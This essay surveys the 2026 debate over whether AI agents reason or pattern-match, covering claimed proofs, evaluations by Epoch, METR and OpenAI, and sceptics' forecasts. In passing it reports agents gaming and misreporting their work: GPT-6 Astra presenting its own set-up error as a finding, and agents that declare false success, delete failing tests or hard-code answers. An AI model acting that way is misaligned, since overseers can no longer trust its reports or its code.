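The exponential time hypothesis concerns 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions. Each condition gives a value for each of three variables and is met if at least one of them has that value. The task is to determine whether any choice of values meets every condition. Trying all the choices takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps, and the best earlier algorithms took roughly 1.31<sup>n</sup>, which is 2<sup>0.39n</sup>. According to the hypothesis, the number multiplying n in the exponent could never fall below some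 fixed positive value. Anthropic (2026) disproved this in *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, so the multiplier shrinks towards zero as problems get larger. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input. OpenAI released its own refutation ten days later, with a computer-checked proof.

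The answer was not in the training data, so recall cannot explain the result. Many published papers relied on the false assumption that no such algorithm existed, and a system that simply continued the most familiar line of thought would have made the same assumption.

Template matching could still explain part of the result. A new algorithm can consist entirely of old techniques in a new combination, and a model trained on thousands of papers can draw on more techniques than any one researcher. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which may mean the solution was closer to known methods than anyone had realised. But people often simplify human discoveries soon afterwards too, because it is much easier to find a better solution once somebody has shown that a solution exists.

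If a problem that specialists had failed to solve for decades counts as near a stored schema, then the template view predicts almost no failures by agents. It becomes the claim that the model found the algorithm by recombining known techniques, which is how many mathematicians would describe their own work. The result meets most of the working definition of reasoning given earlier, but one success cannot show that the model would have changed its solution if the constraints had changed.

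The evidence is also weaker because companies announce the open problems that their models solve but usually do not list the ones that their models fail to solve. A template matcher given a thousand open problems would solve those that happened to be close to known techniques, and the announcements would look impressive. One important new result is still enough to refute the claim that models can never produce one, but selective reporting makes it hard to judge how far from known methods the models can go. To measure that, a company could publish a list of problems in advance, with specialists' ratings of how far each is from existing techniques, and then report every result.

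### Ten thousand agents and a disputed method

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds in a finite time. The computer-checked proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. If they all ran throughout, their combined running time was about a century.

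Despite the effort involved, rough arithmetic makes it unlikely that the agents guessed and the proof checker kept the correct guesses. If a proof needed 30 intermediate results, with ten true candidates at each step and only one that led anywhere, there would be 10<sup>30</sup> possible sequences. If every agent had tried one complete sequence per second, they would have tried about three billion in 88 hours. A checker that could show after each choice whether it was the useful one would reduce the search to at most 300 trials. But a proof checker only checks whether a result follows from what came before, and all ten candidates pass. In a system of this kind, either the models or the people who instructed them must judge which results are worth proving.

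The dispute over credit is partly about which of the two happened. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. He had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, but OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

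If OpenAI is right, the agents found both the method and the proof, and the case resembles 3-SAT. If Buckmaster is right, people may have chosen the method, which could be the part that required the most insight. The agents would then have carried out a plan, though it had a very large number of steps, and no published solution could have served as a template for all of them. The agents could have recalled the full proof only if a finished version of the unpublished argument had reached the model, which is more than Buckmaster alleges. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, produced with heavy use of AI, that infinite speeds can develop with no outside force. This shows that their method was serious, but it does not settle where OpenAI's method came from.

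The 3-SAT result is therefore a cleaner test of the pattern-matching thesis than the more famous Navier–Stokes problem. In both cases, it would help to have the agents' full logs, including the approaches they abandoned and why. If a log showed an agent dropping an approach because it had worked out why the approach must fail, that would be better evidence of reasoning than the finished proof.

### Work that only people can judge

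No program can decide whether a research plan is worth following or a chart is easy to read. Epoch AI tested agents on this kind of work by giving them tasks from its own work. The October test used six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch's staff listed the standards they apply to human employees and judged the results against that list. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to an agent.

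In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to replacing anyone, because the requirements the models met may have been the easy ones. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. When Epoch tested newer models in November, none of the six met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capability (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

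One failure in the October test is especially relevant to reasoning. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended before the model could answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities, although it had all the information it needed to see the mistake. A careful researcher would have checked the set-up before drawing conclusions about the models.

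The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to exercise judgment or infer a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a chart so crowded that it communicated little. Epoch's designer drew a simple chart for the same task. But Hong and colleagues had already dropped a more basic chart task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates it.

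METR added tasks of this kind to its measurements in November 2026, in the update by Kinniment and colleagues. One was the evaluation-design task on which METR's staff found none of the models' work useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. It also reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can clear the bar without being useful. Either way, the models improved at a task that no program can score. Matt Putz of METR expects trends for such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

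### How agents do on OpenAI's own tasks

AI companies can also see what happens when their staff give agents real work. In September OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff still set the priorities and judge the results.

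On 18 November, OpenAI published a second report with the same title, which examines where the agents' performance is uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on a model's training run, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, which here means running a trained model. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI concluded that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on those in METR's original suite, which are easier to complete and to check.

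Naam, whose ratios of 33 and 41 appeared earlier, also argues that the gap is widening. Naam estimates that on 1 September the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

METR's later measurements suggest that the 26.7-hour figure is too high. If the best models have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, and their 80% horizons are four to six times shorter, as in METR's original study, the 80% horizon should be around seven to ten hours. That is 33 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which is close to Naam's more cautious comparison.

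The comparison also depends on the choice of an 80% success rate. OpenAI's agents succeeded 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks and 46% on tasks of two to four hours. If both figures describe similar models and success falls along a curve of METR's shape, the 50% horizon is about two hours, roughly ten times the 80% horizon. METR's 50% horizon of a working week is then about 20 times OpenAI's. The gap between OpenAI's two internal horizons is unusually large, which means that success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Task length is therefore a weak predictor of which tasks agents fail at OpenAI, which fits the large differences between types of task.

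Impossible tasks could account for part of the gap, and Naam lists them among the objections to the comparison. A benchmark's designers try to remove tasks that nobody could complete, but an employee may ask for something the code or data cannot provide. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. This alone would make the 80% horizon 5.5 times shorter on the curve that METR first fitted to GPT-5. If 20% were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

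The supposed slowdown is even less certain. As agents improve, people give them harder work, and OpenAI reports that its researchers did so during 2026. A horizon based on the tasks employees assign each month can therefore grow slowly while the agents improve quickly. METR's tasks, by contrast, stay the same between models, apart from occasional revisions.

### Two explanations of the gap

Even after these corrections, agents do much worse on work from Epoch and OpenAI than on METR's original suite. One explanation, also raised for METR's messy tasks, is that agents are competent only at tasks similar to those that developers trained them on using a checker. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning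 problems that models must solve without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on solving problems without such tools, but it had too little older data to be confident.

The other explanation is that agents lack context and feedback that employees have. A designer at Epoch has seen colleagues reject crowded charts, and an engineer at OpenAI knows which parts of the code are fragile and whom to ask. Outsiders given one attempt and no chance to ask questions would also do badly.

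Neither explanation fits all the evidence so far. Missing context cannot explain why GPT-6 Astra misread its own experiment, and it is a poor explanation of why models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, if the models had the full text. But agents at OpenAI did far better at checking training runs than at inference coding, even though a program can test code for correctness and speed more easily than it can grade a judgment about a training run. The coding tasks may have been harder, or may have depended more on knowledge of OpenAI's systems. The improvement on METR's evaluation-design task also counts against the idea that agents are competent mainly at tasks similar to those a program can check, unless developers have begun to train models on human ratings of similar work.

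A comparison with outsiders could separate the two. Epoch could hire experienced freelancers who have never worked there and give them exactly the materials that the agents received. The freelancers would have one attempt and could not ask questions. Staff would score all the work without knowing who had done it. The freelancers and the agents would then get a reviewer's comments and a chance to revise.

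If agents mainly lack context and feedback, the freelancers' first attempts should also score around 65%, and the comments should help both groups about equally. If agents are competent only on tasks similar to those they were trained on, the freelancers should do clearly better from the start. Even after receiving comments that let the freelancers meet the standard, the agents should make the same kinds of mistake on the next task.

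## What sceptics predicted and how they explained the results

People take little risk of being wrong when they explain a gap between prediction and result that they have already seen. This applies to sceptics who credit agents' successes to scaffolds, retries or verifiers, and to optimists who blame failures on bad prompts or messy tasks. Predictions that either side wrote before knowing the results are better evidence, and so are explanations that people then used to predict other results.

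### Lakatos's test

The philosopher Imre Lakatos observed around 1970 that scientists rarely abandon a theory when a result contradicts it. They usually keep its core and revise an assumption around it. Lakatos thought this was often reasonable and proposed a test for when it is. He called a revision progressive if it predicts something new that observation then confirms, and degenerating if it only accounts for the result that prompted it.

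In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. He calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. A supporter who claimed after each failed search that Vulcan must be smaller would have saved the theory, but it would no longer have predicted anything.

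This is a test of how people defend a view, and people can defend a true view badly. Applying it also requires knowing who said what, and when.

### LeCun, Bender and Hanna

LeCun's 2024 slide claimed that errors compound and that only a major redesign can stop them, which implies that long tasks should have stayed out of reach without one. METR's 50% horizon has since risen from minutes to about a working week, in models that still write one token after another. LeCun could call reinforcement learning or the agent loop a major redesign, though in 2024 he was proposing a different kind of system, which would plan with a world model, an internal simulation of how a situation will develop.

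LeCun later left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs, to build such systems. *The AI Illusion* (Pieraccini, 2026) cites January 2026 press coverage of the company in describing supporters of world models who think language models will not lead to real intelligence. That view restates LeCun's earlier conclusion in a form that is harder to test, because nobody has said how long a task an agent could complete without real intelligence.

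Bender and Koller's 2020 paper is about meaning, but it also contains a guess about behaviour. They imagine a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable used by two people on separate islands to write to each other, and learns to imitate one of them. When a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never connected the words with any objects. Current language models answer such questions sensibly, so the story is a poor guide to what such systems can do. Their answers don't show that they understand, though, because they were trained on far more text about bears and sticks than the octopus had seen.

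In May 2025 Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*, which describes language models as machines for extruding synthetic text. By then agents were solving more than half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The book restates the conceptual version of the thesis, which agents cannot refute by fixing bugs.

The phrase "stochastic parrots" fits later results less well. In November 2026 Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists among the first reactions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's announcement, titled "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis". The 2021 paper that introduced the phrase described models as stitching words together haphazardly, and a haphazard process would almost never produce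 a proof that a computer accepts. Bender could still fairly reply that a proof is no evidence of understanding.

### Chollet's change of view

Chollet conceded more clearly than the other sceptics. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models work much like a memory, and that making them larger gives them more skills without making them more intelligent. His evidence was ARC, a set of puzzles he had designed to be new to every solver, on which GPT-4o scored about 5%.

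In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had not seen before, which no earlier GPT model could do. He suggested that o3 searches at test time, generating many possible chains of written steps for each puzzle and judging which are promising. On this account, the model still draws on what it has memorised, but the search lets it recombine that material into a new procedure.

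Chollet conceded that o3 was different and revised his theory to explain why. He also predicted that o3 might score under 30% on the next version of the puzzles, on which he expected a smart person to score over 95%. The released model scored about 3%. This part of the revision was progressive by Lakatos's test. The part about search is less secure, because Chollet said he was speculating about how o3 worked, and OpenAI staff described it as a language model with more reinforcement learning. If they are right, the model itself did any searching, without a separate program.

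### Marcus before and after Claude Code

In *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, Marcus (2025) repeats his prediction of 1 January 2025 that agents would be "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". This was right for most uses. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes trying and failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu. Software was the main exception, and Marcus's prediction had allowed for some exceptions.

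Marcus went further in other statements from the time. Early in 2025, he argued in *AI agents hype versus reality redux* that nobody could build reliable agents without solving hallucination, and that generative AI lacked the common sense and sound reasoning that agents need. By August he seriously doubted that language models would ever provide a basis for agents because, he said, they mimic without understanding and their errors accumulate over many steps. He told Newport that companies were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools".

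In April 2026, Marcus called Claude Code "the biggest advance in AI since the LLM" in a piece of the same title. The program's source code had leaked, and at its centre Marcus found 3,167 lines of conventional software, largely if-then rules with 486 branch points. He concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, combining a neural network with the explicit rules of classical AI, and not because of scaling (training larger models on more data). He called this a "massive vindication".

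Marcus had predicted that agents would need neurosymbolic AI. But in August 2025 he had asked for rich world models as a central component, and a long list of if-then rules is much less than that. He calls neurosymbolic AI only the starting point.

A greater difficulty for Marcus's claim of vindication is that the agents he had called duds also used symbolic tools. His August article quotes OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Agent can run commands in a terminal, and in April he counted any call to a program as symbolic AI. By that definition the disappointing agents of 2025 were neurosymbolic too, so something else must explain why later ones did better. If Claude Code's own rules explained the improvement, Opus 4.5 should have had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in a plain loop, but METR found no significant difference.

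Marcus's criticism of METR's chart was better supported. In the spring of 2025, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called the chart's time axis arbitrary in *The latest AI scaling graph*. They thought one could assemble two reasonable sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would score 50% on both. Nguyen and Fithian later found that difficulty barely changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, which confirms much of this criticism.

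Marcus and Davis also doubted that the trend would extend beyond software. A commenter at Transformer thinks Marcus was probably wrong, at least on some precise versions of the claim, and cites METR's follow-up work. That work found exponential growth in other fields but from very different starting levels, so supporters of the trend can cite the growth and sceptics can cite the differences between fields.

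In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete software tasks with a 50% success rate up to a length of at least 16 hours of human work. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar and that symbolic tools probably accounted for much of the result. He also had a strong intuition that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of online jobs an AI can do. This is a prediction in Lakatos's sense because it specifies the model, the test and the range of scores.

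In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the Riemann proof amazing but credited months of guidance from a brilliant mathematician, along with the proof checker Lean and its library of more than two million lines of formalised mathematics. He compared the result with the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess. He also recalled predicting in 2024 that methods based on verification would help mathematics more than other fields. This is his best forecast, and the weaker results on messy tasks support it.

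Human guidance explains less of the results. Torres cites Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine*, who compared Alpöge's months of work with Claude to the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Someone still chose the problems, and one prompt can start many agents, but nobody guided those proofs for months.

### The bet with Brundage

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks. If a panel of judges decides that AI systems can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000. At those odds, Brundage needs to be at least 91% confident for the bet to be fair to him. They warn readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds.

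Four of the tasks are within an ordinary adult's reach, such as following the plot of a new film, and two require a human expert. The other four are at the limit of human ability: writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays, making Nobel-worthy discoveries, and translating arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check. To do eight of the ten tasks, AI must do at least two of these four. In early 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to the site's *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

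One of the expert tasks requires an AI to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or conversations with a non-expert, without simply combining existing libraries. On this evidence, agents cannot yet do that. The Bun port was far longer, but it copied an existing program and introduced regressions. In SlopCodeBench, no agent completed a whole problem without failing a test. The 3-SAT algorithm is a better candidate for the task on scientific discovery because Claude found its core without human input, but the judges would have to decide whether it is important enough.

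The bet is valuable because both sides agreed on the terms in advance, but it tests how broad and reliable AI is. Even if agents reasoned well about software, Marcus could win because no model had written a good enough screenplay.

### Kambhampati on mumbling

In 2024 Kambhampati held that language models cannot plan by themselves. Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Kambhampati, wrote that models trained to produce long written working had led recent advances in planning and general problem solving. Kambhampati therefore accepts the improved performance but still disputes the explanation, in particular the idea that the working, or chain of thought, records the model thinking. The Decoder's *Researchers say AI's "chains of thought" are not signs of human-like reasoning* reports that his group called this a kind of cargo cult.

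The journalist John Pavlus interviewed Kambhampati and others for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, published in July 2026. Two months earlier, an OpenAI model had solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. "We are in wondrous times," Kambhampati said of the result. He now places what models do "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He compares the working a model writes out to mumbling to jog one's memory, because he thinks the words need not mean anything as long as they make a useful continuation more likely.

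Unlike the original view, the mumbling hypothesis predicts that if a model's written working only helps it remember, replacing that working with nonsense should often do no harm. Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct working with incorrect or irrelevant text, and the model's performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall. A team at New York University had already shown in 2024 that strings of dots could sometimes serve in place of readable working. Another team found that 30% to 60% of the steps written by leading open models had little effect on their answers to mathematics questions. These results fit the prediction, so the hypothesis improves on the original view as an account of the written working.

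The comparison to mumbling is weaker as an account of the whole model. A person can reason silently while muttering something irrelevant, and a model might likewise reason through internal calculations that the text doesn't record. The comparison also doesn't fit every task. In Sinha and colleagues' addition experiment, models needed written working to add long lists, and it is hard to see how irrelevant text could keep a running total. Replacing only the subtotals with dots would show whether the models were using them.

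Evidence from small or old models also goes out of date quickly. In 2025 Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues used experiments on a small model to argue that chains of thought copy patterns from training. They illustrated this with a response from Google's Gemini that correctly called 1776 a leap year but then placed the founding of the United States in a normal year. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* reports that GPT-5 Thinking solved the same question easily. The programmer Sean Goedecke objects that a toy model cannot support broad conclusions about reasoning models, partly because reasoning probably requires language. Everyone Pavlus interviewed accepted that such negative findings may not apply to the newest systems.

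### Two programmers on what agents leave undone

Kruer and Gorman base their arguments on software work. Jay Kruer wrote *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* a week after OpenAI announced its proof. Kruer argues that models generalise well only to tasks close to those they trained on, and that slight changes to a familiar kind of task can make them fail outright or cheat. This is the template-matching version of the thesis. Kruer attributes the headline results to many agents searching widely while a strict checker rejects their mistakes.

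Kruer considers the Navier–Stokes problem the best possible case for this method. The theorem is its own exact specification, mathematicians had examined it for decades, and Lean's designers built it to reject false proofs, although a few bugs have let some through. Most work has no such specification, and writing one can take more work than doing the job. Kruer's example is processor design, where a project typically has about three specification and validation engineers for each design engineer.

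Kruer also hypothesises that, in this kind of search, the number of agents may matter more than how well each one reasons. The evidence is that small open models found security flaws that Anthropic's Mythos had already found. But reproducing a discovery is easier than making one, because the searchers know that something is there and may know where to look. A fairer test would give many cheap models and a few strong ones the same computing budget and the same unsolved problems. The Pythia models' failures, even with thousands of attempts, suggest that quantity cannot make up for a model that is too weak.

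In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, Jason Gorman (2026) suspects that when people claim an agent ran successfully for hours or days without supervision, the run failed silently. The agent makes a mistake, declares success and builds the next part on top of the mistake. It may also delete a failing test or write the expected answer into the code. Gorman says that mutation testing, in which programmers deliberately insert faults to check whether the tests catch them, usually shows that such code is probably broken and its owners don't know it.

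The maintainers' reviews of passing patches partly support Gorman, since some of those patches didn't work. But silent failure cannot explain agents' success on METR's long tasks in general, because hidden graders decide whether the agent succeeded. Gorman cites a web browser and a C compiler that agents built in experiments by the makers of Claude Code and Cursor, and says neither worked. Cotra, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes similar projects as imperfect but better than most people had expected. Both are probably right, because Gorman is judging whether people can rely on the software, while Cotra is comparing it with forecasts.

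Gorman also expects that nobody will ever achieve reliable long autonomous runs with this technology or anything like it. This is a real prediction, but it needs a definition of "reliable", because Gorman could still ask for 99% if a future agent completed 95% of week-long tasks, as measured by hidden tests. The Bun port doesn't refute the claim, since Sumner watched the port for most of the 11 days.

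### Scaffolds, retries and verifiers put to the test

Each of the sceptics' three explanations began as a response to success, but each also makes a prediction.

If the scaffold does the reasoning, putting a better model in the same scaffold should improve results only a little, and an elaborate scaffold should clearly beat a plain one. Mehtiyev and Assunção's comparison of models within SWE-agent contradicts the first prediction, and METR's test of commercial scaffolds contradicts the second. Pieraccini also tested a travel assistant that had to find flights and hotels within a budget. With the same amount of computing, a single agent did as well as several arrangements of specialised agents. He has not yet published the details.

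Defenders of the scaffold explanation can retreat to saying that a model needs some loop and some tools. That is true, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show that the wrong setup can hide most of what a model can do. But this weaker claim no longer predicts that any particular model will fail, so the explanation has become degenerating.

If the agents succeed through retries, single attempts should succeed far less often than the best of many, results on the same task should vary from run to run, and the cost of running agents should grow faster than the length of the tasks they can complete (their time horizon). For fixing bugs, the first two predictions failed. Opus 4.6 solved nearly as many fresh issues in one attempt as in the best of five, and most of METR's repeated runs on the same task gave the same result. Redwood Research addressed the third prediction in *Most recent progress probably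 isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*. A reader of that piece suggested testing the prediction by comparing how quickly the cost of running the models doubles with how quickly their time horizon does.

The retry explanation is more plausible for open mathematical problems. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, and companies seldom publish their failures. If Kruer is right about the role of numbers, large groups of cheap models should soon produce comparable results. Confirming this new prediction would make the retry explanation progressive for mathematics.

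The verifier explanation fits the results best, but it combines two claims. The first is that agents succeed because a checker corrects them while they work. If so, they should fail when they cannot run one. GPT-5 nano did fail without a checker, but the Doubao agent did well with almost no recorded checks. The unit distance proof may be another counterexample. When Pavlus asked whether Lean had verified the model's work, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean". Outsiders can't check the model's original working for use of Lean, because OpenAI released only a rewritten summary.

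The other claim is that models improve most where a checker can score them during training. Marcus predicted this in 2024, and Kambhampati builds his account of training on it. It implies faster progress in code and mathematics than on research plans, charts and philosophical arguments. The findings from METR and Epoch AI mostly fit this pattern, so the revision is progressive, meaning that it predicts new results as well as explaining old ones.

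However, this prediction's success is only weak evidence for the pattern-matching thesis, because uneven feedback would produce the same results in a system that reasons. Sceptics need a prediction that distinguishes reasoning from template matching, such as Kruer's claim that slight changes to a familiar task cause failure. The disguised repositories tested that claim by changing names and layout, and the agents kept at least three quarters of their successes. Changing what a task requires would be a harder test.

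### How optimists explain failures

When a model fails, optimists often blame poor elicitation, meaning that the testers chose prompts, tools or settings that did not bring out what the model can do. They predict that the same model will succeed with better prompts, tools or settings. This prediction held for GPT-5.4 in Brainfuck and, to a lesser degree, for GPT-5.6 Sol in the ARC-AGI-3 games. But asking for good code in SlopCodeBench did not stop the code from deteriorating.

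The claim that an AI would have succeeded with a better setup becomes ad hoc when nobody has built that setup. *Hurtling through 2026* scores several forecasts, including one about computer games that AI creates from a one-paragraph prompt. The forecaster doubts that any existing game meets the strict terms, since people probably made many changes along the way, but thinks a good general-purpose scaffold could probably produce one that does. This may well be correct, but until someone builds the scaffold, it protects the forecast much as astronomers could have protected Newton's theory by supposing that Vulcan, the planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit, was too small to see.

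Sceptics attribute agents' successes to good scaffolds, while some optimists attribute their failures to poor ones. Comparisons on software tasks suggest that the choice of scaffold now matters much less than the choice of model. If so, neither explanation is strong for those tasks.

Bubeck gives a different explanation for the puzzle failures that Apple researchers reported in 2025. He attributes them to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have it. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, considers the replies to the Apple paper weak. Bubeck told Pavlus that it would be interesting to run the same puzzles on a current model, which would test his explanation.

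Optimists usually explain poor results in real work by saying that the tasks are messy. Marcus and Davis objected that this explanation leaves out too much. Early versions of GPT failed to count the words in passages of a dozen words, although the task is not messy and conventional software has done it for decades. The proposed trial with freelancers at Epoch would test one form of the optimists' explanation, that messy tasks are hard because agents lack context and feedback.

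Some optimists have based numerical forecasts on their explanations. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* accepts that checking matters and predicts that, by the end of 2026, agents should have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. The Bun and GitHub rewrites fit the first prediction, although people supervised both and two announced successes cannot establish a success rate. The second matches Marcus and Gorman's view of reliability. This forecast is better than most from either camp because it covers where agents will fail as well as where they will succeed.

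Optimists have also published their errors. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compares events with the group's scenario of very rapid progress. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion in the scenario, but AI was speeding up software research less than in the scenario. The group attributes this mainly to starting from a wrong estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, which it has since revised. Cotra instead underestimated AI progress, as she acknowledges in the title of her post.

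The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually good test because people had named it in advance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI. He says sceptics could previously suspect that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but people had singled out this one as a warning sign for three decades. He adds that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected one around 2035. The result counts against the view that AI could not contribute to such a proof, but because Alpöge also worked on it, it is unclear how much of the reasoning was Claude's.

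### Researchers who leave the question open

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, told Pavlus that training models to write out their working improves their results, but that the text may not reflect what happens inside the model, and much of it can be removed. In her own research, she found that reasoning models solved some visual puzzles by surface-level shortcuts. She compares the models with AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structure, which works through statistical associations that nobody fully understands. Scientists use it anyway, but Mitchell would like systems to be right for the right reasons, because otherwise nobody knows when to trust them.

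Mitchell also introduced Pavlus to a 1976 complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott that researchers named parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then believed the names. He suggested calling the main loop "G0034" and seeing whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Pavlus thinks "reasoning model" and "chain of thought" are names of this kind. The same caution applies to the sceptics' terms "retrieval" and "mimicry", which also name processes that nobody has fully observed.

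Tal Linzen, who works at New York University and Google, cares whether a system can apply an algorithm reliably, whatever people call that ability. Researchers can measure this by giving a model a procedure it has never seen, making the inputs longer and changing one rule partway through.
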